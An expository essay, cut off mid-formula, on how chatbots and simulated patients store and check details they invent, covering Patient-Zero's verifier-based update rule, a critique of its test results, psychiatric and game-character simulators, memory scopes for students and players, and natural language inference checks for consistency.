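Facebook's BlenderBot 2, released in 2021, was an early chatbot that kept such a record of its own statements. Its developers meant it for small talk that could continue over weeks or months. Earlier chatbots could use only the recent conversation, so one that said it loved pizza on Monday might say it preferred sushi by Friday.

In the chatbot described in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a summarising model read each message from both the user and the chatbot, and produced either a short summary or a signal that there was nothing to save. Before each reply, the program ranked the saved summaries by relevance and passed the top five, along with the recent conversation, to the model that wrote the reply. The standard software held up to 100 summaries, a limit that Atkins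 and colleagues call arbitrary.

BlenderBot 2 could already write invented facts back into memory. If it claimed to have a dog, the program could save that claim and supply it to the chatbot again a month later. But the summariser received one message at a time, without the question before it. If the chatbot answered "Two weeks, with the boys", the summariser could not determine what had lasted two weeks. No step compared a new summary with the ones already saved.

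By 2023 a general-purpose language model could do the summarising from instructions alone. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite a single running summary at the end of each session. If Sᵢ is the text of session i and Mᵢ is the memory after it, the update is

Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, P)

where P is the prompt with the instructions, and the memory starts out empty. The prompt asks for the key personality traits of "both the user and the bot", in no more than 20 sentences. In one example, the memory records that the bot enjoys walking and running. In the second session the bot mentions that it has joined a new gym, and the model works this into the summary. In the third, the bot talks about the flexibility of its 24-hour membership. No chatbot has ever belonged to a gym, but this one can now keep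 its story straight.

Some earlier systems edited a list of saved sentences with separate operations such as replace, append and delete. According to Wang and colleagues, this required good training dialogues labelled with the right operations. Rewriting the whole summary avoids this requirement and lets new information replace outdated information.

Each new memory depends only on the latest session and the previous memory. If the model leaves out a detail, that detail can't return unless somebody mentions it again. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a minor detail, such as a trip to Portugal, the detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites (0.95¹⁰). A mistake in the summary can last just as long as a correct detail, because the model no longer has the old session to check it against.

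Neither design gave authored facts any special protection. This matters little for a chatbot that makes up its character as it goes along, but it matters for a simulated patient, whose inventions must not change the authored case.

### Patient-Zero's update rule

*Patient-Zero* adds this protection. Its developers at Tsinghua University first posted it in 2025 and have since revised it. The patient starts with a written record. A program splits the record into *atomic facts*, the smallest separate pieces of information. "Wunderlich is 48, works in hospital finance and has two sons" would become three facts. A checker can then identify which fact an answer contradicts, and the program can add a new fact without rewriting the others.

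In the revised version, the patient has two memories, named after kinds of human memory. The semantic memory holds facts from the record, including the patient's identity, medical history, psychological traits and way of speaking. The episodic memory stores details that come up during the dialogue.

When the doctor asks a question, the patient model writes a candidate answer. Before the doctor sees it, a verifier compares it with the known facts and labels it consistent, contradictory or neutral. In the revised version, the verifier is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with no extra training. If the candidate contradicts a known fact, the program discards it and the patient model writes another. If the known facts fully support the candidate, the program sends it to the doctor and leaves the memory unchanged. If the candidate adds a detail that contradicts nothing, the program sends it and stores the new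 detail.

Let A be the set of authored facts, D the set of facts added during the dialogue, and K = A ∪ D everything known so far. Let R be the candidate answer and f a new fact that the program extracts from it. The update rule then comes to this:

- If R contradicts any fact in K, discard R and generate another answer.
- If R adds a fact f that contradicts nothing in K, send R and set D ← D ∪ {f}.
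- If R adds nothing, send R and leave D as it is.

The 2025 version kept the authored and added facts in one set, so its rule adds f directly to K. Keeping them apart lets a builder empty D and get the original patient back.

### Three questions to Wunderlich

Suppose A consists of these atomic facts from Wunderlich's record: he is 48, works in hospital finance, has two sons, has lost 10 kg in six weeks, drinks 4 to 5 litres of water a day, has had several minor infections recently, and has been allergic to penicillin since childhood. Nobody has spoken to him yet, so D is empty.

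A student asks whether he has any allergies. The candidate answer is that he has been allergic to penicillin since childhood. The record contains all of this, so the program sends the answer and D stays empty.

The student then asks whether he has been on vacation recently, and the candidate answer is that he spent two weeks in Portugal in August. The verifier finds nothing in A that supports or contradicts the trip. The program sends the answer, extracts the trip as a new fact and stores it in D.

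Finally, the student asks what he took for his infections. The first candidate is "amoxicillin", which the verifier should reject because of the penicillin allergy. The patient model then produces "Nothing, I just waited for them to pass." This answer is new and compatible with the known facts, so the program sends and stores it.

| After the question about | Rejected candidate | Contents of D |
|---|---|---|
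| Allergies | None | Empty |
| Vacation | None | He spent two weeks in Portugal in August. |
| Medicine for the infections | Amoxicillin | He spent two weeks in Portugal in August. He took nothing for his infections. |

The stored trip reminds the model what it invented, and the verifier can also use it to reject contradictions. If a later answer claims that Wunderlich spent all of August at home, the verifier can check it against the trip in D and reject it. Before the second question, a summer at home would have passed the same check, and the program would have stored that instead. When several inventions are compatible with the stored facts, the patient's later answers have to agree with whichever one the model happens to produce first.

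The third question depends heavily on the verifier's judgement. By strict logic, a man who took amoxicillin may still be allergic to penicillin, since a doctor could have prescribed it by mistake. The verifier therefore has to recognise that the answer conflicts with ordinary medical practice, and it can miss such conflicts. It is instructed to choose "neutral" when the evidence for a contradiction is too weak. *Patient-Zero* calls this conservative because it avoids rejecting good answers. But neutral details are the ones the program stores, so the rule makes it less cautious about what it adds to memory.

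Writing a new answer also takes time and may fail. The revised verifier's settings allow up to three attempts. If 30% of the candidates for some question contradict the record, and the attempts are independent, all three fail 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The builder needs a fallback reply for the patient in those cases, perhaps "I'm not sure." Retrying also helps only if the answers can differ. At temperature zero, the model would answer "amoxicillin" every time unless the program told it what was wrong.

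D will also grow faster for some patients than for others. *Patient-Zero* gives each patient one of six speaking styles, including reserved, verbose and pleasing. A verbose patient may add several details in every reply, while a reserved patient's short answers contain little to store.

### Answers that are partly new

Each final answer to the three questions for Wunderlich was entirely old or entirely new, but answers often mix the two. For example, Holderried and colleagues' GPT-4 patient said that both sons were fit and that his wife had not been feeling sick either. If Wunderlich gives this answer, everything except the existence of the two sons is new.

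The 2025 version of *Patient-Zero* defines the labels for one known fact at a time. For an answer R and a known fact F, the label is

- entailment if R ⊨ F
- contradiction if R ⊨ ¬F
- neutral otherwise

where R ⊨ F means that F must be true if R is, and ¬F means that F is false. The answer about the family implies that Wunderlich has two sons, so its label for that fact is entailment. It implies nothing about penicillin, so its label for the allergy is neutral. In fact, nearly every answer is neutral towards most of the record. Even "I'm allergic to penicillin" has no bearing on where he works.

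The rules are to leave the memory alone for an entailment label and to consider storing something for a neutral one. Neither version ranks one label above the other, so an answer that gets both seems to call for both actions. In the 2025 version's step-by-step procedure, one neutral label is enough to start extracting a new fact, so the program looks for something to store in almost every answer. The revised version leaves memory unchanged only after a fully grounded answer, so a partly new one should also lead to storage.

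It is unclear what the program would store from the answer about the family. *Patient-Zero* does not include the instructions for extracting facts, and its procedure has only a single new fact, not a list. The program might save the wife's health but not the sons', or save the whole sentence as one entry that is no longer atomic.

The 2025 version's explanation also doesn't match its procedure. In the explanation, a new fact must be neutral towards every known fact, but in the procedure it only has to avoid contradicting them. Suppose the known facts include that he has two sons. "His two sons are healthy" implies that fact, so it isn't neutral towards it. The program would leave the new fact out under the first condition and store it under the second.

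This affects many of the details worth keeping. "The weight loss began after Easter" implies that he has lost weight, and "the rash from penicillin lasted a week" implies that he reacted to penicillin. Under the stricter condition, the program would store the trip to Portugal but not the details that elaborate on the case, which a student is more likely to ask about again.

The order of the steps can cause a stranger error. In the printed procedure, the program can extract and store a new fact before it has compared the answer with the whole record. Suppose the candidate answer is "I was in Portugal for two weeks and took amoxicillin there for a sore throat." The program first compares it with his age, finds it neutral and extracts the trip. The trip contradicts nothing, so it goes into memory. When the program reaches the penicillin allergy, it discards the answer but doesn't remove the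 trip. If the next candidate is "No, I stayed at home", the verifier can now reject that too, because it conflicts with a trip the patient never mentioned. (A working program may do this in a safer order than the printed procedure.)

A builder can avoid these problems by splitting the answer into atomic claims, just as the program splits the record. Call the claims c₁ to cₘ. If any of them contradicts K, the program discards the whole answer and stores nothing. Otherwise it sends the answer and stores every claim that the known facts don't already imply:

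D ← D ∪ {cⱼ : K ⊭ cⱼ}

For the answer about the family, the program would skip the claim that Wunderlich has two sons. It would store that both sons are fit, that he is married and that his wife has not been feeling sick.

This version also reverses the direction of entailment. It tests whether the known facts imply the claim, while the formula in *Patient-Zero* tests whether the answer implies a known fact. The direction matters when an answer is vaguer than the record. "I'm allergic to an antibiotic" follows from the recorded penicillin allergy but doesn't imply it, so the original formula labels the answer neutral, and the program may store it as new. One such entry does no harm, but many would fill the memory with less specific versions of facts already recorded.

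Splitting the answer doesn't have to make checking slower. With 50 known facts and three claims, comparing each claim with each fact takes 150 comparisons. The procedure as printed could take about 2,500, because it compares the new fact with all 50 known facts again after each neutral label. A builder could reduce this by extracting once, or by giving the verifier all the facts in one prompt, though the verifier might then overlook some.

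### What the test results measure

The researchers tested the revised patient in conversations with Doctor-R1, a language model trained for medical consultations. They told it to probe the patient for weaknesses. The table compares the full system with three reduced versions.

| Version of the patient | Answers consistent with the record | Factual recall (F1, out of 100) | Hallucination rate | Resistance to leading questions |
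|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100.00% | 33.27 | 1.82% | 97.22% |
| Without the verifier | 81.36% | 7.88 | 10.45% | 69.17% |
| Structured record that never changes | 93.18% | 14.41 | 2.73% | 79.90% |
| Record as ordinary text | 90.00% | 15.39 | 4.55% | 87.72% |

The largest differences are between the first two rows. *Patient-Zero* attributes them to its two-part memory and calls the weaker version a patient without that memory. But its appendix describes this version as the full framework without the verifier, so the program accepts every answer. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of checking answers.

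The version without the verifier did worse than the two simpler patients on all four measures, possibly because it kept storing its answers and unchecked errors led to more errors. If so, storing without checking is worse than not storing at all. But the appendix doesn't make clear whether this version still updated its memory, so the result is only suggestive.

The patient with an unchanging record comes closer to isolating the effect of storage. If it had the same verifier as the full system, any difference between them would come from storing new details. But the appendix doesn't mention a verifier for this version, and a patient with an effective one should not have contradicted its record in nearly 7% of answers. It probably lacked both storage and a verifier. A patient that checks its answers but never stores anything new would have been the most useful comparison.

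The paper doesn't report the number of dialogues either, but all eight percentages for consistency and hallucination match whole numbers of answers out of 220. For example, 179 of 220 is 81.36%, and 23 of 220 is 10.45%. If each version gave 220 answers, the full system hallucinated in 4 of them and the patient with an unchanging record in 6. That difference of two answers is far too small to attribute to storing invented facts.

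On the same test, the best scores among four earlier patient simulators were 97.95% for consistency, 27.04 for factual recall, 2.00% for hallucination and 94.87% for resistance to leading questions, though no single simulator achieved all four. The full system beats each of these scores, but by much less than it beats its own version without the verifier.

The measures provide little information about invented details. Consistency is the percentage of answers that do not contradict the original record, as judged by a model that assigns the same kinds of label as the verifier. If the judge resembles the verifier, a score near 100% is almost guaranteed, because the program has already discarded the answers that the judge would mark down. Because answers are compared with the original record, a patient could also mention two weeks in Portugal, later describe a summer spent entirely at home,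 and still score 100%, even though the main reason to store the trip is to prevent that contradiction.

The hallucination rate counts made-up symptoms and medical history. It excludes an invented vacation, however often the patient changes it, but would include an invented appendix operation, even one that fits the record. Yet the update rule allows the patient to mention such an operation and requires the program to remember it, so the measure, taken literally, counts as an error something the memory is designed to accept.

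Factual recall has a similar problem. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the record's key medical facts that the patient mentioned with the share of the medical facts the patient stated that were in the record. An invented medical fact lowers the second share even if it is compatible with the record. A patient who recited the whole record after the first question would score close to 100, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more realistic patient either.

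The result for leading questions is the hardest to explain from the update rule. These questions press the patient to admit a symptom they don't have. The verifier can reject a "yes" to chest pain if the record rules it out, but if the record doesn't mention chest pain, a "yes" contradicts nothing and the program should store it. The high score suggests either that most of the questions were about symptoms the record denied, or that the verifier did more than the rule requires, perhaps by treating the symptom list as complete or by using knowledge of the disease.

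Sixteen medical students also tried the patient. Their average ratings ranged from 5.69 out of 7 for improving communication skills to 6.31 for offering a low-risk place to practise. They did not rate whether the patient remembered what it had told them.

### Notes written after the patient has spoken

The psychiatric simulator by Mohta and colleagues, posted in November 2026, also stores details missing from the patient's profile, but does so after the patient has answered. A separate model call receives the profile, the existing notes and the latest exchanges. It returns only new or changed information, which the program adds to the notes under broad topics such as family and daily life. All other entries stay as they were, so a conversation about work can't erase the trip to Portugal, as it could if the model rewrote the whole summary.

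The patient can answer before this update finishes. In *Patient-Zero*, the doctor receives an answer only after the verifier approves it, and each rejection adds to the delay. That delay would be more noticeable in the psychiatric simulator, whose patient speaks aloud through an animated figure. The simulator's notes may lag behind the conversation, but the model that writes the answers also receives the last 12 exchanges. A detail from the latest exchange therefore remains available during the next 11, which gives the update plenty of time to finish.

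In exchange for this speed, the program saves each detail unchecked. If the patient's profile lists a penicillin allergy but the patient mentions amoxicillin, the clinician hears it and the update records it. The updating model has the profile and might detect the conflict, but its task is to record what the patient said. A separate evaluator scores each answer for consistency and other qualities, and the system uses these scores to learn which behaviour suits the patient in a given situation. This may improve later conversations, but it doesn't stop an inconsistent answer from reaching the clinician or the notes.

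The notes also record questions that the patient refused to answer or avoided. A patient who angrily refuses to talk about his father in the fifth minute should not discuss him cheerfully in the thirtieth as if the question were new. A program that extracts only medical and personal facts would store nothing from "I'd rather not talk about that", but a psychiatrist may want to return to the refusal.

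### Secrets and lies

The program initially withholds some facts in the psychiatric patient's profile from the model that writes the answers. It releases each fact only when the clinician has met a specific condition and the patient's trust is high enough. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive.

Mohta and colleagues also remove unrevealed secrets from the profile before each update of the notes. Suppose the patient has been drinking heavily since losing his job and tells the clinician only that it has been "a rough year". If the profile still included the drinking, the model might write "rough year, drinking heavily" in the notes. These go into the next prompt, so the patient could then reveal the secret before the clinician had earned his trust.

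But withholding the secret means that the patient model can contradict it. If the clinician asks about alcohol early on, the model may answer "a beer at weekends", and the updating model will record this without detecting a conflict. This may work out well for drinking, because when the secret becomes available, the patient can admit that he played it down, as a real patient might. It works less well if the secret is that his brother died last year and the model has already invented a brother in Delhi who phones every Sunday. The clinician might reasonably take those calls for a delusion.

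A verifier could prevent this without revealing the patient's secrets. It would compare each candidate answer with the whole profile, including the secrets, and return only a decision to accept or reject to the patient model. Mohta and colleagues describe no such check, and their system is still in development, with no test results so far. Adding the check would also bring back the delay that their design avoids.

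The check would also need an exception for lies. If the record states that a patient drinks heavily, "I hardly drink" contradicts it, and the rule in *Patient-Zero* requires a different answer. A simulated patient who always follows this rule can't hide his drinking or misremember a date. The paper's consistency score also counts all such departures from the record as errors, although many psychiatric interviews depend on them.

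One remedy is to store what the patient said separately from what is true of him. "He hardly drinks" conflicts with a record of heavy drinking, but "He told the clinician that he hardly drinks" doesn't, so both can stay in memory. The psychiatric simulator's notes already take this form, since they record what the patient has told the clinician. The program can use them to keep the patient's story consistent while the profile still contains the truth. For the trip to Portugal, it makes no difference which kind of entry is stored until somebody decides whether Wunderlich really went.

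## When should details be invented, and which users should share them?

Before any student meets Wunderlich, a teacher could decide whether he went to Portugal. If a program invents the trip in advance, the teacher has time to review it, ask a doctor about it and remove it. If the patient invents it during an interview, any check has to take seconds because the student is waiting for an answer.

The builder must also decide which students will hear about the trip afterwards. The system can discard it when the interview ends, keep it for whenever the same student returns, or make it part of Wunderlich's life for every student. The last option needs the most careful checking, because a mistake would reach all of them.

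### Writing the details in advance

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI interviewer on simulated psychiatric patients. A program called PsyCPG takes anonymised health records with psychiatrists' diagnoses and expands each one into a person's story before the interview begins.

Three separate model calls prepare the material. One turns five personality scores, drawn without regard to the illness, into a description of how the patient behaves. This call doesn't receive the case, so it can't turn a reserved temperament into social anxiety. Another picks two to five suitable entries from a catalogue of 195 written by a psychologist, which covers matters such as privacy and family involvement. The third searches the record for evidence of self-harm, harm to others or abuse.

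The model then writes the patient's story. It may add how a symptom feels, what the symptom stops the patient from doing, and harmless character details. It may not add an episode of illness, an exact duration or a severe symptom just to make the diagnosis fit better. A final call compares the story with the original record and extracts a list of facts. Each entry includes the period it refers to, a rule about when the patient may mention it, and an *origin label* showing whether the fact came from the record, from elaboration based on the diagnosis, or from character development.

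One sample patient is a 30-year-old woman whose record describes a constant fear of serious illness, sometimes rabies. Her list also includes the detail that she used to be warm and sociable in small groups of family or friends, which is labeled as character development. With these labels, a psychiatrist reading the list can see at once which details to distrust.

If the check produces only warnings, the program revises the story once and checks it again. It discards any story with a serious error. Of 320 records, 212 became usable profiles, 16 of them after a revision. The 212 profiles contain 2,480 facts, or about 12 per patient. The program then freezes each profile. The patient answers from the profile and the conversation so far, and saves nothing for the next interview.

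A builder can discard a third of the profiles before the conversation, when nobody is waiting, but PsyCPG lost them unevenly. It kept 38 of 40 cases of obsessive-compulsive and related disorders and only 36 of 76 mood disorders, so a course that relied on such a filter could end up teaching mostly the conditions that are easy for the program to write. The same model wrote and checked the stories, and no human had to approve a profile before use, so mistakes that the model doesn't detect could get through.

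Two psychology experts tested the result on 30 cases. Each case had two versions, one played from the raw record and one from the PsyCPG profile, and each expert interviewed only one version of each case. The PsyCPG patients scored 4.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.83 for the raw-record patients. The experts found at least one kind of error in 4 of the 30 PsyCPG interviews and 16 of the 30 raw-record interviews.

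Most of that improvement had little to do with invention. The PsyCPG patients sounded less artificial and revealed less at a time. Important clinical facts unsupported by the record appeared in one PsyCPG interview and two of the others, which is no real difference. Interviews were limited to 16 exchanges, which left little time for the unusual questions that expose gaps. The experts also named the intended diagnosis first in 29 of the PsyCPG interviews, compared with 24 of the others. However, Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that elaborating on a patient based on the diagnosis can introduce clues, so some of these patients may have been easier to diagnose than the real ones.

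### Building a record in stages

*Patient-Zero* goes further and invents the whole record from the name of a disease. It does this in four stages, writing an outline of the disease (O), the patient's background (B), the symptoms (S) and the examination results (E). If c is the disease, the probability of a particular record is

p(O, B, S, E | c) = p(O | c) × p(B | O) × p(S | B, O) × p(E | S, B, O)

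Each part therefore has to suit the earlier ones: the symptoms must fit the patient's age and habits, and the test results must fit the symptoms. The program draws attributes such as age, sex and smoking from preset probabilities and rejects impossible combinations. Drawing them without a language model helps keep the patients from all turning out alike.

After each stage, ordinary code checks what it can, such as the order of dates and whether a laboratory value is physically possible. A language model checks relations that are hard to express as rules. If a section fails, the program rewrites it, up to a fixed number of attempts.

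The developers compared this procedure with reduced versions, using GPT-4.1 to generate 200 records for each. The consistency score measures whether the parts of a record fit together medically.

| Version of the record generator | Consistency (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 95.86 |
| Checks only once, at the end | 92.26 |
| Without the fixed rules | 88.60 |
| Without the controlled draw of attributes | 86.26 |
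| Without the language model's check | 84.92 |
| Four stages with none of these controls | 80.46 |

Checking only at the end lowered the result by 3.6 points, while leaving out the language model's check lowered it by almost 11. Checking at every stage helps, presumably because a wrong age in the background will already have shaped the symptoms and test results by the time a final check finds it. But a single check is still worthwhile if a builder has time for only one.

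These scores apply to the written record and don't show how many questions it can answer. The patient still adds details during the conversation. The records may also be too tidy. Doctors who compared them with real ones said that real records have missing fields and muddled reasoning. *Patient-Zero* lists this idealisation as its method's main limitation.

### Letting students find the gaps

Holderried and colleagues found gaps in Wunderlich's profile by letting students question him. They reviewed 301 exchanges in which the profile covered the question only partly or not at all. In 86 of them, the profile needed more detail on an existing item, such as the time of day when a symptom occurred. In another 60, it needed a new item, such as diet, sport, pain or travel abroad. The researchers revised the profile accordingly.

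The researchers did not add answers to the other 155 questions to the profile. Of these, 141 were medically sensible, but their answers had no bearing on Wunderlich's illness, and 14 were not medically relevant. The researchers wanted a short profile so that teachers would not have to write down a patient's views on everything.

However, an invented answer can make an irrelevant question relevant. Whether Wunderlich keeps pets doesn't matter to his case until the agent playing him invents a parrot. Parrots can give their owners a lung infection, which could explain why he gets short of breath when he exerts himself. A line reading "no pets" would have prevented this, but its author would have had to foresee that pets could matter.

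More rounds of student questions would reveal more gaps, though never all of them. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next question will raise a new topic. After N questions, it is about n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of topics that have come up exactly once. If there were 40 such topics among the 826 exchanges with Wunderlich (Holderried and colleagues don't report the number), nearly 5% of further questions would be on new topics. That would be about 1.3 questions, on average, in an interview of the median length, 27.5 exchanges.

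Adding a detail can also raise new questions. If the teacher writes that the patient spent two weeks in Portugal, students will ask where he stayed, what he ate and whether his sons fell ill too. They will have far less to ask about if the teacher writes that the patient has not been abroad for five years. Where the case allows it, a teacher can therefore save a lot of work by ruling out a topic instead of adding details to it.

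### What human actors may make up

Medical schools have trained people to play patients since the 1960s, so they had to deal with missing details long before language models. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) describes how much freedom these people have. One sample role is a hairdresser with red, cracked hands. The brief covers the skin problem in some detail, but under "House and family" the only instruction is "use your own". At the other extreme, the actor rehearses every response. Cleland and colleagues use the term *standardized patient* only for someone trained to present the case the same way to every student.

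*Tips on Being a Successful Standardized Patient*, from the Canadian medical school NOSM, allows standardized patients to ad-lib information outside the script "as long as it makes sense within the scenario". Builders set a similar rule when they let a chatbot add compatible details.

The rule suits human actors better than chatbots because humans can answer from their own lives. The person playing the hairdresser can name their own children and will give the same names next week. A language model with the same instruction may invent different children for each student. Two human actors in the same role will also have different families, but this hardly matters in a practice class.

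Cleland and colleagues explain that standardized patients let all examination candidates face the same test situation, even when several actors play one patient at different sites. An improvised answer can fit the scenario and still give one candidate a different test.

### Two candidates, one patient

Suppose a medical school uses Wunderlich's original profile in a graded examination and lets the chatbot invent compatible details. The first candidate asks whether he has travelled recently, and he says he spent the whole year at home. The second candidate asks the same question fifteen minutes later, and he says he spent three weeks trekking in Nepal in the spring and had diarrhoea for much of the trip.

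Neither answer contradicts the profile, but nausea, exhaustion and weight loss after a trip like that could point to a gut parasite. The second candidate sensibly asks about drinking water, food and the health of the other trekkers, and runs out of time before getting to the family history. The candidate therefore misses the points for finding out that Wunderlich's mother had diabetes, because of a clue the examiners never included.

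This can be unfair even if it happens rarely. If 200 candidates take the examination, half of them ask about travel, and the patient invents such a trip one time in twenty, about five candidates will get the harder case. They are unlikely to complain, because they don't know what the others heard.

Saving the first answer and sharing it would give later candidates the same trip, but it would also let the first candidate to ask affect what is in everyone else's examination. If the patient tells that candidate about a trip to Nepal, everyone who asks afterwards gets the same false clue. If candidates at different sites ask at the same moment, the patient could also invent two different answers before the program saves either.

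A better approach is to let the patient improvise in rehearsals. Teachers or volunteers question him for a week, and the program collects what he invents. A teacher then goes through the list, keeping "no travel abroad" and removing Nepal. Before the examination, the school freezes the profile and switches off saving. If a candidate asks about something the profile doesn't cover, the patient says he doesn't know.

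### One session, one user or everybody

A program can control who shares a detail by attaching identifiers to each stored entry and searching only the entries with matching identifiers. With *session scope*, the program can retrieve an entry about Portugal only in the conversation that produced it. With *user scope*, it can retrieve the entry whenever Wunderlich talks to the same student, and with *shared scope*, whenever Wunderlich talks to anyone.

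Session scope is enough for a single practice interview, and it limits the damage from a bad invention. User scope is useful when a student follows a patient over time. Cleland and colleagues cite several studies in which students learned to manage chronic disease better by seeing the same simulated patient more than once. On a second visit, Wunderlich should remember the trip he mentioned and the advice the student gave him.

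Advice that one student gives Wunderlich should stay out of his conversations with other students. If he tells a student he has just met that "you told me last week to cut out sugar", the student will be baffled. So a builder who wants all students to hear about the same trip, as a fact about Wunderlich's life, still has to keep each student's encounters with him separate.

### When players compare notes

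The argument for sharing invented details among users is strongest in multiplayer games, because players talk to each other. *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game, had around 190,000 simultaneous players on Steam when PC Gamer wrote about its chatbot characters. Players were already posting about their conversations on Reddit and enjoying getting the characters to contradict the official story. If an innkeeper tells one player that he lost a brother in the war and another that he is an only child, somebody will soon notice the contradiction.

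According to GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?*, the chatbot characters don't affect the game's lore (its official background and history). That protects the story from details they invent, but a player who hears about the dead brother has no reason to care, since the brother exists only in that chat.

Keeping a shared story consistent is difficult. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a survey of research on characters run by language models, reports that these characters routinely contradict themselves within a session, and that none of the systems it reviewed kept its story coherent for long across sessions.

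Some games are better when players don't share invented details. In the detective game in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025), Sarah is always guilty and manipulates her colleague Mark into confessing, but the conversations differ each time. The designers regard this variety as a reason to play again. If an alibi Mark improvised in one game were kept for all players, the next player could read it online before questioning him.

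### From improvisation to official story

A game could keep improvised details private at first and share the good ones after a review. Several documented systems do part of this.

*Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a program that automatically checks changes to a game world. When a player acts, the model returns a passage of prose and a separate list of proposed changes to that world. If the player walks into a tavern, the prose mentions the smell of ale, while the list contains only the player's new position. The program accepts and logs a change if it has the right format, if whoever proposes it has permission to change that part of the world, and if the game's rules allow it. The permission check is the most useful for invented facts, since it could allow an innkeeper to make up his own childhood but not the king's. The checks can't catch a permitted detail that makes a bad story,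 and no human reviews it.

*CALYPSO* (Zhu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) has a human review invented details during the game. The system gives the dungeon master, who runs a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, descriptions and ideas to use or develop. Players see a detail only if the dungeon master passes it on. This is probably the best review an improvised detail can get, but it requires an attentive person at every game.

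*Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative* (2024) moves the review to after the game. In the text adventure *Dejaboom!*, 28 players tried to prevent an explosion in a village, with GPT-4 improvising what the villagers said. GPT-4 then turned the game logs into a diagram of the players' strategies, and the researchers picked out those missing from the designers' own playthroughs, which designers can use as ideas for a later version. But because the method collects what players tried, it would miss an invented detail, such as a villager's brother, unless a player built a strategy around it.

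Online communities have more formal procedures for additions that players write themselves. *Lore Canonization Guidelines* (2022), from Aurora Station, a role-play server with human players, gives the lore writers 14, 30 or 60 days to decide on a proposal, depending on how much it would change. A new city counts as a small change and a new planet as a large one. Players may not propose an organisation that gives their own character considerable power. Accepted additions go on the server's wiki, where everybody can read them.

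*Alien Worlds*, a science-fiction game, combines a language model with a vote. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Alien Worlds’ Lynx LLM allows users to create and vote* describes a model called Lynx that uses the official lore to help players draft additions to it. Alien Worlds' *Tokenized Lore UI Guide* says a proposal needs 50.1% of the votes within 28 days, and players get more voting power by committing more of the game's currency. The scheme began in January 2025, and Alien Worlds reported in an update that five of ten proposals had become official. A vote like this measures what the players who commit the most currency want, so it is a weak check on whether a new story fits the old ones.

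No documented game appears to take a character's improvised answer, have a person review it, and make it a shared fact that the character later repeats. Each step exists separately, and the main obstacle to combining them may be volume. Five accepted stories are manageable, but 190,000 players could prompt characters to invent more details in an evening than a team of writers could read in a year. A builder would need to send the writers only the details that matter, perhaps those that several players have asked about.

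### What a companion should keep to itself

Companion chatbots need shared memory for the details they invent about themselves and separate memory for what each user tells them in private. If Maya, a companion with many users, tells one user that she grew up in Lisbon and another that she grew up in Oslo, both will be displeased if they find out.

Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, describes a companion system built on this distinction. The program keeps one memory of the persona's own life, which all users share, and a separate memory of the persona's relationship with each user. For every reply, it searches the two memories independently and then selects what to use from each. Li warns that if the two memories merge, one user's private history can become part of the persona that everyone meets. A user could also deliberately plant false memories in the shared persona.

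Suppose a user called Anna tells Maya that her husband has gambling debts. A program with one memory might save "Maya is worried about Anna's husband", and Maya might mention this the next day when another user asks how she is. Separate user and persona memories should prevent that. Li reports that the system kept them apart in limited tests, but the longer audit of the system lists the boundary between them as unverified.

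Separation can also fail less obviously, when a detail about the agent's own life reveals something a user said. To comfort Anna, Maya might invent a brother who lost his house through gambling. The program would put the brother in the shared memory because he is part of Maya's life, even though Maya invented him only because of what Anna said. If Anna's husband uses the same app and Maya tells him about this brother, he may well guess that Anna prompted the story.

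To prevent this, a builder could have the model write the shared part of Maya's life between conversations, with no user's messages in the prompt. Anything she makes up during a chat would be stored for that user only. *AutoPersonas* also runs between conversations to generate its persona's life, but its inputs include the persona's relationships with users, so private material could still influence what it generates.

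A life invented this way can become repetitive. Li had eight models each write 200 events covering 40 days in one persona's life, and between 79% and 88% of the events repeated an earlier theme. In a separate comparison with one model, Li's method for adding variety reduced repetition from 61.8% to 39.4%. Li withholds the details of that method, so other builders will have to find their own way to add variety.

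## How can an invented fact be checked against known facts before it is stored?

A program needs a way to compare an invented detail with the facts it already has, whether it invents the detail before or during a conversation. The verifier in *Patient-Zero* uses *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it.

### From small talk to simulated patients

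In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), Welleck, Weston and colleagues applied this task to small-talk chatbots. One chatbot of the time answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and "what do you do?" with "i'm a doctor". To train a model to detect such conflicts, the researchers used conversations in which each person played a character described in a few sentences. Crowdworkers reduced each sentence to its main fact, such as (I, have_pet, dog). Two sentences with the same fact counted as entailment. The researchers produced contradictions by changing part of a fact, such as short to tall or three sisters to four. This gave them 310,110 training pairs.

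They also counted two statements as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to make both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. A verifier applies a similarly loose standard when it rejects amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

Their best model correctly labelled 92% of pairs in a test set that human annotators had confirmed. They then used it to choose between possible replies, lowering the score of any that contradicted the character's description. On questions about what the character had, such as pets, the share of contradictory replies fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation, because the candidate replies to every question included ten contradictory ones.

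In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the labels to train the chatbot itself, rewarding replies that entailed part of its description and penalizing replies that contradicted it. They counted a reply as consistent if it was either entailed by or neutral towards each sentence of the description, so a reply that is neutral towards all of them passes.

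Neither project dealt mainly with gaps. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending*, did. In their example, a chatbot with no family in its description claims to be a grandfather of four and then says it might be single all its life. Their program fills such a gap with a ready-made sentence from a collection of other characters' facts. One version gives each candidate the score

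S = 0.75r + 0.25(1 − c) + 0.10e

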